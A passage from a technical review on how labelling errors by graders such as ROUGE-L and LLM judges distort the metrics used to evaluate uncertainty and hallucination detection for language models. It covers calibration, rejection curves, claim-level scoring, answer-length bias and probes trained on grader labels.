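This is a reasonable description of people who mostly make mistakes on hard cases, but it fits automatic graders less well. ROUGE-L rejects a long correct answer even when it is obviously correct. It also always gives the same answer the same label, so the probability of an error on a rejected correct answer is 1, which violates the last condition unless one groups similar answers.

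Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, expect both human and judge labels to contain systematic errors that depend on the sample. In their experiments, such errors in training labels, unlike random ones, significantly reduced the performance of detectors of false answers. This matters for probes trained on a grader's labels.

The 2016 paper proves that, when the conditions of Menon and colleagues hold, a method close to the highest attainable AUROC on the wrong labels is also fairly close to the highest attainable AUROC on the true labels. It doesn't prove that two imperfect methods keep their order. Suppose a grader rejects 90% of a group of correct answers that are hard to judge, and makes no other mistakes. This grader can meet all four conditions, but if method Y scores that group like wrong answers and method X doesn't, Y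 can still overtake X. The guarantee for near-optimal methods is also loose here. With the numbers of correct and wrong answers from the example, a method 0.01 short of the best attainable AUROC on the grader's labels could be about 0.10 short on the true ones.

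## Calibration error, rejection curves and graded scores

AUROC is the most common summary metric for uncertainty methods. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists how several dozen methods were evaluated. Of these, most methods that compare sampled answers had been tested on ranking, and all the Bayesian methods, which treat the model's weights as uncertain, had been tested on calibration. Other metrics measure how much a system gains by withholding its least certain answers. Wrong labels affect each of these metrics differently.

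### Calibration and the severity of the grader

Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, and expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a method departs from this. The evaluator sorts the $N$ answers into $m$ bins by confidence and compares each bin's mean confidence with its share of correct answers. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin $B_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{m}\frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_b)-\text{conf}(B_b)\big|$$

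The Brier score needs no bins. It averages the squared difference between each answer's confidence $c_i$ and the grader's label $\hat h_i$ (1 or 0):

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-\hat h_i)^2$$

A lower expected calibration error (ECE) is better. Suppose a method gives a confidence of 0.7 to each of 100 answers, and 70 of them are correct. The method is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. A grader that rejects a fifth of the correct answers, and makes no other mistakes, labels only 56 correct, which raises the measured ECE to 0.14. AUROC is 0.5 with either set of labels, counting ties as half, because every answer has the same confidence.

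The Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.27 in this example. About a third of the increase comes from the gap between 0.70 and 0.56. The rest arises because the grader's labels are closer to an even split, which makes them harder to predict. With the same grader, a method that gives every answer a confidence of 0.56 has a measured ECE of 0, even though it is underconfident by 14 points.

Published results show the same contrast between ranking and calibration. When Kuhn and colleagues changed the grader on TriviaQA, AUROC hardly moved, but measured accuracy fell by as much as 11 points. Because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and overall accuracy, a method that was perfectly calibrated at the higher accuracy would have an ECE of at least 0.11 under the strictest grader.

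GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness prompt and ROUGE-L with its best cut-offs shrink AUROC by nearly the same factor but have opposite effects on calibration. Of the 900 answers that Valjakka and colleagues collected, the human annotator accepted 55%, GPT-5.4 14% and ROUGE-L 72%. A method perfectly calibrated against the human labels would look overconfident by 42 points with GPT-5.4's labels and underconfident by 17 points with ROUGE-L's.

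Even a grader that gets the overall accuracy right can distort the calibration error, because the formula for $\hat\pi$, the share of answers labelled correct, also applies within each bin. Claude Opus 4.7 with the factual prompt accepted 56% of the 900 answers, almost exactly the human share. If its errors are unrelated to confidence, a bin where 90% of answers are correct would appear to have 82% correct, and a bin where 10% are correct would appear to have 22%. A calibrated method would therefore look overconfident at the top of the confidence scale and underconfident at the bottom.

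Evaluators must convert scores such as perplexity to a scale from 0 to 1 before computing ECE. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* compares several conversions on tasks whose answers a program can check exactly. The conversion with the lowest ECE replaces each score with the share of correct answers among training answers with similar scores, but it worsens AUROC. If a faulty grader labeled the training answers, the converted scores would reflect how strict that grader is. In the example with 70 correct answers, the conversion would output 0.56, and test labels from the same grader would match that figure.

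### Rejection curves and confident mistakes

Calibration matters when someone reads the confidence as a probability. A system that only withholds doubtful answers needs a good ranking and an accurate generator, and a risk-coverage curve measures the two together. Coverage is the share of answers the system gives, starting with the most confident. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. With the answers sorted from most to least confident, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over every possible cut-off:

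$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-\hat h_i)$$

A lower score is better. The most confident answer is included at all $N$ cut-offs and is the only answer at the first. A failure at position $r$ in the confidence ranking therefore adds $\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{r}+\dots+\frac{1}{N}\right)$ to the score. Among 1,000 answers, a failure in first place adds 0.0075, while one in the middle adds 0.0007.

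Suppose a method ranks all 900 correct answers above all 100 wrong ones. Its true AURC is 0.0052. If the grader mistakenly marks just the most confident answer wrong, AURC more than doubles to 0.0127, while AUROC falls from 1.00 to 0.99. Strict graders are prone to this error because a good method's most confident answers are mostly correct.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in image classifiers. It compares two confidence scores on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One score came from the more accurate classifier and ranked its predictions better, but had the worse AURC. Only four of its 446 failures produced the first four peaks in its risk curve, and those peaks extended to a coverage of about 27%. For both scores, the most confident failures were on images that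 were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. This evidence comes from images, but AURC weights text answers in the same way.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of failures by all answers instead of only those the system gives. Averaged over the cut-offs, this becomes the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC):

$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-\hat h_i)$$

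Under AUGRC, a failure ranked first by confidence weighs about twice as much as one in the middle, instead of eleven times as much under AURC. In the example with 1,000 answers, the one wrong label raises AUGRC by about 20%. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six image datasets.

AUGRC doesn't remove the effect of a severe grader, as another result from Traub and colleagues makes clear. With $p$ for the generator's accuracy,

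$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,p(1-p) + \tfrac12(1-p)^2$$

If a grader lowers the measured accuracy from 70% to 56%, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) of a method with an AUROC of 0.5 rises from 0.15 to 0.22, even though the method ranks the answers in the same order.

The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) corrects for accuracy by comparing a method with the best and the random order. It is the main score in the LM-Polygraph benchmark, which Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) describe in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*. They plot the average quality of the remaining answers as the system rejects more and more of the uncertain ones. They then compare the area under that curve with the area for a random order and for an oracle, which rejects the worst answers first:

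$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{method}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. Researchers still use PRR widely. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), for example, uses it as its primary metric.

If the quality of an answer is either 1 or 0, the area under the curve is 1 minus AURC. PRR is then a rescaled AURC, and confident correct answers with wrong labels still affect it strongly. The one wrong label in 1,000 lowers PRR from 1.00 to 0.92. In published data, PRR usually differs little from AUROC. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* reports nearly perfect rank correlations between PRR and AUROC when it pools all answers, and cites correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 on other datasets.

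Wrong labels have a more direct effect when developers use them to set the cut-off for withholding an answer. *IntroConformal* (2026) does this for a model that describes images, with a procedure meant to keep the risk of error below 10%. With clean labels, the system abstained in 25.0% of cases, and its true risk was 5.4%. Randomly flipping 5% of the claim labels raised abstention to 53.5%, and flipping 15% raised it to 77.1%, while the true risk fell below 0.1%. The flips made the risk look higher than it was, so the procedure chose a stricter cut-off. The paper warns that systematic errors could instead make the cut-off too permissive, as might happen with a grader that accepts too many false claims.

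### Graded scores for translations and summaries

The quality of translations and summaries is a matter of degree. PRR can use a continuous quality score directly, without a cut-off for correctness, which Vashurin and colleagues consider a major advantage. They score translations with AlignScore and COMET, a neural model for rating translations, and summaries with AlignScore and ROUGE-L. They measure calibration as the mean squared error between the confidence and the rescaled quality score.

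With graded scores, a uniformly severe metric that subtracts the same amount from every score, or halves them all, leaves PRR unchanged, although it can change the calibration error. The distortion in PRR comes from errors that vary from one output to the next. On news summaries, conditional PMI, a method that accounts for how probable the text would be without the source document, had a far higher PRR than any other method when ROUGE-L measured quality. It had no such advantage with AlignScore, and Vashurin and colleagues suspect that the advantage reflects the limits of ROUGE-L.

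Length is one source of such errors. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, tested six metrics that rate translations without a reference. They lengthened passages of professional translation, which they treated as error-free, from one segment (one or two sentences) to five. Every metric scored the longer passages lower in all ten languages, by 1.5 to 13.5 points on a 100-point scale. Giving MetricX a reference translation reduced the drop but didn't eliminate it.

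Zhang and colleagues traced the length bias in MetricX to its training data, which contain few long translations without errors. They also compared 1,759 pairs of short and long paraphrases that two professional annotators had judged equally good. Trained metrics tended to rate the shorter version higher, while a Gemini-2.5-Flash judge rated the longer one higher in 58% to 59% of cases. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the metric and on whether the longer text has more content or only more words.

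When a metric marks down long outputs, the oracle rejects them early, and any uncertainty score that rises with length gains PRR. The size of this effect on ordinary test sets is less clear. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025), a paper on removing the effect of length from uncertainty scores, fits straight lines to quality against length for single translated sentences and concludes that translation metrics are practically independent of length. In its appendix, however, 45 of the 72 slopes differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. The slopes are small, at most 0.18 on rescaled axes, and differ in sign, whereas those for sequence probability are often between 0.3 and 0.5.

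This doesn't contradict the results for longer passages, because sentences vary less in length. The slopes also mix bias with real differences in quality, whereas Zhang and colleagues held quality constant. AlignScore rises with the length of news summaries, and the cause is uncertain there too. Longer summaries may cover more of the article, as *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* suggests, but ruling out a bias in the metric would require human ratings.

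### Long answers split into claims

A biography can be mostly right and still contain a false date, so a single label for the whole text isn't very informative. Claim-level evaluations split an answer into short statements and give each one an uncertainty score and a label. This adds sources of error, because a program has to identify where each claim begins and ends, and a grader needs evidence for every claim.

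In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, GPT-4 labels claims from biographies as supported, unsupported or unknown, and the evaluation drops the unknown ones. On small samples that people also labelled, GPT-4 was right on 98% of English claims and 89% of Arabic, Russian and Chinese ones. Only 15.6% of the sampled Russian claims were false, so 89% is only slightly better than the 84% that calling every claim true would have scored. In the full Russian set, GPT-4 labelled 58.6% of claims unsupported. At 89% accuracy, it could have labelled at most about 27% of the sample that way, so the sample doesn't seem to represent the full set.

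Removing claims with doubtful labels makes the remaining labels more reliable but changes which claims the methods are tested on. For *MUCH*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 label 34,145 claims from 6,448 answers in four languages. They kept an answer only if the two judges agreed on every claim in it, which left 75.6% of the answers and 60.8% of the claims. Agreement between two human annotators rose from κ = 0.797 before filtering to 0.922 after.

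This filter removes long answers more often, since each additional claim gives the judges another chance to disagree. If they agree on each claim with 95% probability, independently of the others, an answer with four claims is kept 81% of the time and one with twelve only 54%. According to the counts in *MUCH*, the rejected answers had 8.5 claims on average and the kept answers 4.3. The paper gives 5.3 for the rejected answers, but that is the average for all answers before filtering. The AUROCs of the five methods tested on the remaining claims range from 0.732 to 0.772, and the methods might rank differently on the rejected answers, which are longer and more disputed.

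*SpanUQ* (2026) labels a passage as uncertain when sampled answers disagree about it, without using a fact-checker. Independent annotators found that 22.3% of the high-uncertainty passages were correct. They also found that 8.6% of the low-uncertainty passages were wrong, because the generator had repeated the same false claim in every sample.

The number of claims also overstates the independent evidence. *IUQ* (2026) obtains 9,035 claims from 485 answers and uses GPT-4o to check each claim against a Wikipedia article. The answers cover only 100 subjects, so an omission in one article can produce wrong labels for dozens of related claims. Confidence intervals that treat the claims as independent would be too narrow.

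Even with perfect labels, the size of the unit being scored affects the result. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* compares small units, such as one number in a matrix, with whole lines. AUROC was significantly higher for lines, while calibration was more stable. Pooling units from all answers also lets a method score well just by separating easy questions from hard ones. Within single answers, many models' AUROCs for small units were only between 0.45 and 0.7.

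Claims also differ in importance, but a plain AUROC counts a wrong aside as heavily as a wrong main point. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), people label each claim's importance as well as its factuality. Two further annotators relabelled 50 of the claims using the same evidence passages as the original annotators, and all three sets of factuality labels agreed on 94% of those claims. Because the passages were supplied, this figure doesn't include errors from searching for evidence.

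The table lists the label errors that matter most for each summary number.

| Summary number | What it measures | Label errors that distort it most |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Whether correct answers have lower uncertainty than wrong ones | Errors related to the uncertainty score; independent errors pull it towards 0.5 |
| ECE | Gap between confidence and accuracy | A grader that is too strict or too lenient, overall or within a bin |
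| Brier score | Calibration and separation of right from wrong answers together | Overall severity, and wrong labels on very confident or very doubtful answers |
| AURC | Average share of errors among the answers given | Wrongly rejected answers with the highest confidence |
| AUGRC | Average share of all answers that are both given and wrong | Overall severity; confident mistakes count less than in AURC |
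| PRR with correct/wrong labels | Gain from rejecting uncertain answers, relative to an oracle | Wrongly rejected answers with the highest confidence |
| PRR with graded scores | The same gain, measured in quality | Metric errors that follow length or another property related to uncertainty |
| Claim-level AUROC | Ranking of individual statements | Bad splits, missing evidence and the removal of disputed claims |

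## Answer length as a bias shared by graders and uncertainty methods

Suppose a generator answers 100 questions. Half of the answers are correct and half are long, and length is unrelated to correctness, so each of the four combinations occurs 25 times. The grader labels short answers accurately but marks every long answer as incorrect.

| Answers | Number | Grader's label |
|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 25 | correct |
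| Short and wrong | 25 | wrong |
| Long and correct | 25 | **wrong** |
| Long and wrong | 25 | wrong |

An uncertainty score that is only the length of the answer is worthless here, with a true AUROC of 0.5. But the 25 answers labelled correct are all short, and 50 of the 75 answers labelled wrong are long. In two thirds of the pairs, a short answer labelled correct meets a long answer labelled wrong, and length puts them in the right order. In the other third both answers are short, and length does no better than a coin toss:

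$$\hat A = \tfrac23\cdot 1+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac56 \approx 0.83$$

A perfect method, with a true AUROC of 1, gets 0.83, the same as a word count. It does no better than chance on pairs that contain a long correct answer, because long and short correct answers should get similar scores. A method that ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.80 gets only 0.70.

Few graders fail every long answer. If the grader rejects only a share $f$ of the long correct answers, the measured AUROC of length is

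$$\hat A = \frac12+\frac{f}{4-f^2}$$

| Long correct answers rejected | Length (true AUROC 0.50) | Good method (true AUROC 0.80) | Perfect method |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| all | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Answer length scores higher than the good method once the grader rejects more than 75% of the long correct answers. ROUGE-L was about that strict with Mistral's answers on NQ-Open when the prompt contained no examples.

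Conversely, a score that falls as answers get longer, and is otherwise just as worthless, would get 0.17 with the strictest grader.

### Which scores depend on length

Every additional token lowers sequence probability. Perplexity averages over the tokens instead, but that only changes the dependence.

The fado question illustrates why. Suppose the generator gives "Portugal" a probability of 0.5, whether it answers with that one word or with "Fado is the national music of Portugal". The other six words mostly repeat the question, so each might have a probability of 0.99. If each word is one token, negative sequence probability barely changes, from −0.50 for the single word to −0.47 for the sentence, but perplexity falls from 2.00 to 1.11. The generator is equally unsure of the country in both cases, but perplexity averages over all the words, and six of the seven in the sentence are easy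 to predict.

In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin and colleagues found this pattern in real outputs by regressing several uncertainty scores on output length for translations, summaries and school mathematics problems. In the German-to-English translations by Llama 3.1 8B, for example, uncertainty based on sequence probability rose with length. Perplexity and mean token entropy (the average entropy of the generator's next-token distribution) fell with length, although both are supposed to be unaffected by it.

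Scores computed from several samples can also depend on length, though less directly. Semantic entropy adds up the probabilities of whole answers, so it inherits some of their dependence on length. Long answers also contain more details that can differ between samples and split them into separate clusters. Length also limits eRank, because $L$ hidden states can't span more than $L$ independent directions. A one-token answer therefore has the lowest possible eRank.

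Santilli and colleagues measured the rank correlation between uncertainty scores and answer length in both tokens and characters. Several methods had significant correlations, some positive and some negative. *The Illusion of Progress* reports ordinary (Pearson) correlations for six methods. LogDet measures how widely the hidden states within a single answer spread.

| Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
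| EigenScore | 0.826 | 0.894 |
| eRank | 0.763 | 0.803 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.436 | 0.631 |
| LogDet | −0.185 | 0.311 |
| Perplexity | 0.841 | −0.423 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.305 | −0.753 |

On Mistral's answers, EigenScore has a correlation of 0.894 with answer length, which means that a linear fit on length accounts for 80% of the variation in EigenScore. EigenScore's formula doesn't include length, so the link must come from the answers themselves. Perhaps the questions that get long answers also get varied ones.

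The two length-normalised scores are also strongly related to length, but in opposite directions for the two generators, so dividing by length evidently does not correct for it consistently. A grader that fails long answers would make perplexity look better than it is on Llama and worse than it is on Mistral.

According to that table's caption, the methods "primarily capture length effects", but correlations can't establish this. If wrong answers really are longer, any method that detects them will correlate with length, even if length plays no part in how it works.

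### The same scores under seven graders

Santilli and colleagues tested whether these correlations affect published rankings by changing only the grader and keeping the answers and uncertainty scores fixed. Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B answered questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SimpleQA and SQuAD. The researchers compared six uncertainty methods (negative sequence probability, perplexity, mean token entropy, entropy over sampled answers, semantic entropy and probes) and two length baselines, the number of tokens and the number of characters in the answer. Seven graders, including ROUGE, BERTScore, AlignScore and a prompted judge, supplied the labels.

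Averaged over datasets and generators, the length baselines were competitive with the uncertainty methods under the overlap and embedding graders but came last under AlignScore and the prompted judge. The rankings of negative sequence probability, perplexity and the probes also changed greatly between graders. Grading errors unrelated to the uncertainty scores would be unlikely to reorder the methods like this.

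The researchers then looked for the cause in the graders. Among answers on which all four annotators agreed, ROUGE-L F1 depended heavily on length and favoured short answers, whereas AlignScore did not. The evidence therefore supports both parts of the explanation, that some uncertainty scores rise with length and that some graders reject long answers. This evidence is observational, since the experiment didn't vary length while holding everything else constant. Santilli and colleagues name another possible shared cause, unusual vocabulary, which might both raise uncertainty and reduce word overlap.

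The study grew out of a workshop paper, *On a Spurious Interaction Between Uncertainty Scores and Answer Evaluation Metrics* (Santilli, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which examined why two earlier papers had reached conflicting conclusions about uncertainty methods. One had graded answers by overlapping substrings, the other with a language-model judge. Santilli, Xiong and colleagues ran both protocols and traced the conflict to the graders, finding that overlap grading had raised the results of scores that are sensitive to length, such as sequence probability. Ielanskyi and colleagues say this research re-examined the results of the semantic entropy paper by Farquhar and colleagues, among others. *On the Protocol for Evaluating Uncertainty in Generative Question-Answering Tasks*, which seems to be another version of the workshop paper, reports the same finding for systems that choose which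 questions to answer.

The 2025 paper suggests that length may also explain why negative sequence probability ranked so high in the 2023 comparison by Fadeeva and colleagues. If so, that ranking was a weaker reason to choose the method than it seemed. The method is also attractive because it requires less computation than most other scores.

### Length baselines under a judge

*The Illusion of Progress* tests three length baselines: the length of the graded answer, the mean length of ten sampled answers, and the standard deviation of those ten lengths. The table gives AUROCs averaged over NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA, with semantic entropy for comparison.

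| Generator and prompt | Answer length, ROUGE-L | Answer length, judge | Mean length, ROUGE-L | Mean length, judge | Spread of lengths, judge | Semantic entropy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, five examples | 0.692 | 0.671 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.751 | 0.773 |
| Mistral, five examples | 0.865 | 0.693 | 0.821 | 0.713 | 0.610 | 0.732 |
| Llama, no examples | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.675 | 0.760 |
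| Mistral, no examples | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.864 | 0.645 | 0.530 | 0.712 |

When the prompt contains no examples and ROUGE-L is the grader, the length of a single answer has the highest average of the paper's nine scores for both generators. Anyone who trusted those labels would conclude that counting tokens is the best way to detect a wrong answer.

With the judge's labels, the AUROC of answer length on Mistral without examples drops from 0.908 to 0.644, which loses about two thirds of its lead over chance. On Llama with examples, it hardly drops. Examples keep most answers short, so there are fewer long correct answers for ROUGE-L to reject.

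Length still scores well above chance under the judge. *The Illusion of Progress* concludes in its abstract that simple heuristics based on length "can rival complex detection techniques". With five examples in the prompt, mean length comes within 0.05 of semantic entropy on Llama and within 0.02 on Mistral, averaged across datasets. Without examples, the gaps are 0.08 and 0.07. Length matches semantic entropy on some datasets but is clearly worse on others. For Llama with examples, both score 0.730 on NQ-Open, but on TriviaQA semantic entropy scores 0.849 and mean length 0.716.

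The paper probably reports each of these AUROCs for whichever direction of the score works better. None of the 216 AUROCs in its two full tables is below 0.5, although twelve lie between 0.50 and 0.52, and some worthless scores should have landed slightly below chance. Choosing the direction this way makes no difference to the length baselines if, as the paper reports, wrong answers tend to be longer. But it matters for perplexity on Mistral, which has an AUROC of 0.852 on NQ-Open with ROUGE-L labels. Perplexity falls with length on Mistral, and long answers are marked wrong under ROUGE-L, so the answers labelled wrong may well have had lower perplexity, which is the opposite of what an uncertainty method should produce.

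### Repeating the same content

The paper also tries to isolate length by experiment. It takes Mistral's answers and duplicates their sentences, which makes the answers longer without adding any content. The AUROC rises each time:

| Dataset | No repetition | Repeated once | Repeated twice | Repeated four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
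| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

The table has no label for the uncertainty method, but it is probably perplexity. The first column matches the paper's results for perplexity without examples on NQ-Open and TriviaQA. It doesn't match on SQuAD, where perplexity scored 0.516, and this discrepancy is unexplained.

The ROUGE-L formula may explain why repetition has this effect. With a one-word reference, an answer that contains it passes the cut-off of 0.3 only if it has at most five words. If the program repeats every answer once, the original can have at most two words to pass. After two or four repetitions, only one-word answers still pass. Each round of repetition makes the labels depend less on whether the answer is right and more on its original length, so a score that tracks length agrees with the labels more closely.

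The experiment is good evidence that an AUROC based on ROUGE-L can rise when the truth of the answers has not changed. It is weaker evidence of how large the problem is, because real generators don't repeat each sentence five times, the table has no matching row with the judge's labels, and repetition makes text more predictable, which changes perplexity as well as the labels.

### Why the two studies disagree about length

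Santilli and colleagues found that length baselines ranked last when a judge graded the answers, whereas *The Illusion of Progress* found that they performed close to semantic entropy. The studies share three datasets and one generator, Mistral-7B v0.3, but differ in most other respects.

| | Santilli and colleagues | *The Illusion of Progress* |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the generator | one brief but complete sentence | as briefly as possible, with or without five examples |
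| Generators | Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, two versions of Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B |
| SQuAD passage in the prompt | yes | no |
| Length baselines | length of the graded answer | length of the graded answer; mean and spread over ten samples |
| Judge | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o-mini |

The two studies disagree less when compared on the baseline they share, the length of the graded answer. Under the judge in *The Illusion of Progress*, this baseline does less well than mean length, ranking between fourth and eighth of the nine scores depending on the generator and prompt. Mean length uses ten samples, so it can detect that a question tends to draw long answers even when the graded answer is short. Some of the other scores in that study are also weak, which helps the baseline's rank. LogDet, for example, averages only 0.520 on Llama without examples. Length came last for Santilli and colleagues,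 but a score can come last with an AUROC well above 0.5 if the others are higher.

The instruction probably accounts for much of the rest. A generator that must write one complete sentence produces roughly the same form of answer whether its uncertainty is high or low. If the prompt instead gives five short examples, such as "Paris" and "Cheetah", the generator can answer in one or two words when its uncertainty is low. When its uncertainty is high, it may produce a longer explanation, hedge or refusal. Under that prompt, a long answer departs from the expected format and is therefore evidence of uncertainty.

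*The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as wrong answers. With examples in the prompt, they make up about 27% of Llama's wrong answers on NQ-Open and SQuAD. Answer length predicts wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.69 on both datasets. If every refusal were longer than every correct answer, the AUROC on the remaining answers would be 0.57, the lowest value consistent with the published figures. For Mistral, which rarely refuses, the same calculation gives at least 0.65 on all three datasets. Refusals could therefore explain most of the result for Llama on two datasets but very little of the result for Mistral.

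The role of the prompt is a plausible guess, because nobody seems to have given the same generator both instructions and compared the length baselines under one judge.

### Bias or a real sign of error

Length was unrelated to correctness in the constructed example, but in real data the two are often related. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that Mistral's wrong answers are longer than its correct ones under the judge's labels, and that the wrong answers in HaluEval, a separate collection of true and false texts, show a similar pattern. The paper offers two explanations but tests neither. A model that is making something up may add context to keep the text coherent, and one early error may lead to others.

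Judge errors could explain this result instead, since judges also make more mistakes on long answers. According to the formula for length in the constructed example, the judge would have to reject about two thirds of the long correct answers and no short ones to raise an uninformative length score to the 0.693 that answer length reached on Mistral with examples. In the paper's comparison with human labels, the judge rejected 24 of 130 correct answers, in a sample with an unusual number of difficult cases. Even if half of those 130 answers were long and all the rejections fell on them, length would get only about 0.60. These estimates are rough because real lengths are not just "short" and "long", but judge errors alone are unlikely to explain the result.

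School mathematics provides cleaner evidence because checking a final number requires no judgement about wording. Vashurin and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell significantly as the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B got longer. Harder problems need more steps, and each step can introduce an error. Length is a real sign of error here, though it reflects the difficulty of the problem more than the generator's state.

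In the one-sentence answers that Santilli and colleagues collected, however, AlignScore separated correct from wrong answers without its scores varying with length. That could hardly have happened if the correct answers had been much shorter than the wrong ones.

Answer length helps predict correctness in some settings and not in others, and graders such as ROUGE-L exaggerate the relationship in both. A real relationship is useful to someone who only wants to catch wrong answers, but if it depends on the generator failing to follow a format, a new prompt or generator can remove it. Length also takes almost no computation, so a method that needs ten samples and an entailment model is worth using only if it outperforms length.

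### Removing length from the score

One response is to leave the grader alone and correct the uncertainty method. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* does this with a linear regression. It takes a set of outputs, needs no labels for them, and fits a line that predicts the uncertainty score $u$ from the length $|y|$. The corrected score is the residual, the part of the score that the line doesn't predict:

$$\hat u(y) = a\,|y| + b, \qquad u^{\text{deb}}(y) = u(y)-\hat u(y)$$

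Suppose the line predicts 0.30 for an answer of 10 tokens and 0.90 for one of 40. If the 10-token answer scores 0.40, it is more uncertain than expected for its length, and its residual is 0.10. If the 40-token answer scores 0.80, its residual is −0.10. The raw scores rank the long answer as more uncertain, and the corrected scores reverse the order.

In the constructed example, this correction would reduce the length score to zero for every answer, so its measured AUROC would fall to 0.5, the correct value.

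Vashurin and colleagues use the plain residual for translation, where they consider quality nearly independent of length. For summaries and mathematics they add a second line, which predicts quality $q$ from length:

$$\hat q(y) = d\,|y| + g, \qquad u^{\text{deb}}(y) = u(y)-\hat u(y)-\hat q(y)$$

If long answers really are worse, the last term raises their uncertainty again. This version needs quality labels for the training outputs, but not for new ones.

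The table gives the average change in the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). The measure of quality is COMET for translation, AlignScore for XSum (a set of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles), and accuracy for GSM8K.

| Score | Translation | XSum | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | +0.09 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Mean token entropy | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
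| Entropy of sampled outputs | +0.07 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Entropy of sampled outputs, length-normalised | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Word overlap between sampled outputs | 0.00 | +0.03 | 0.00 |

In translation, the scores that depend most on length gain the most, and word overlap between samples, which depends on it least, gains nothing. The best corrected score also beat the best raw one, or tied with it, for all 24 combinations of generator and language pair under COMET. The largest gain was from 0.45 to 0.59. (The paper also prints these comparisons for two other quality metrics, MetricX and XCOMET, but the two sets of figures are identical throughout, so at least one of them is probably a copying error.)

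On GSM8K, the correction doesn't improve sequence probability, presumably because that score already rises with length, as the errors do. It improves perplexity and mean token entropy considerably, but for them it both removes a trend and adds a length baseline fitted to labelled data. We can't tell from the 0.09 how much of the improvement comes from each.

The plain residual can do harm if length carries information about correctness. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and that 80% of the correct answers are short and 80% of the wrong ones are long. Suppose also that a method's scores don't depend on length for answers of the same correctness, and that they follow a bell curve that sits one standard deviation higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. The method's AUROC is then 0.76. Long answers still score 0.6 standard deviations higher on average, because more of them are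 wrong. The regression subtracts this difference as if it were length bias, and the AUROC falls to 0.67 even though the method had no length bias.

Adding the quality line back restores the 0.76 in this example only because changing an answer from correct to wrong raises the score by exactly one unit. The formula adds uncertainty and quality directly, so if the score were on another scale, it would restore too much or too little. A straight line may also fit badly, as Vashurin and colleagues acknowledge for dialogue and multi-step reasoning.

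The quality labels normally come from a grader, and if that grader is ROUGE-L, its penalty on long answers becomes part of the fitted quality line. The correction would then reintroduce the length bias it was meant to remove from the uncertainty score, and a test with ROUGE-L labels would wrongly show an improvement.

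## Other errors that graders and uncertainty methods share

Length is the easiest shared bias to study because words are easy to count. Graders and uncertainty methods can also share training labels, a language model or a sensitivity to phrasing. For most of these biases, researchers have measured only one side, usually the grader's errors, so the effect on the scores of uncertainty methods is an inference.

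### Probes trained on a grader's labels

A probe trained on a grader's labels learns to predict the grader's verdicts, including any mistakes that follow a pattern. It can't learn random mistakes, because nothing in the hidden states predicts them.

Take again the grader that rejects all 400 wrong answers and 100 of the 600 correct ones, and suppose the hidden states reveal which 100 those are. Two probes each learn their training labels perfectly:

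| Training labels | AUROC with true labels | AUROC with the grader's labels |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| The grader's labels | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The second probe is worse because it can't tell the 100 correct answers that the grader rejected from wrong ones. But the probe looks perfect when the same grader labels the test answers.

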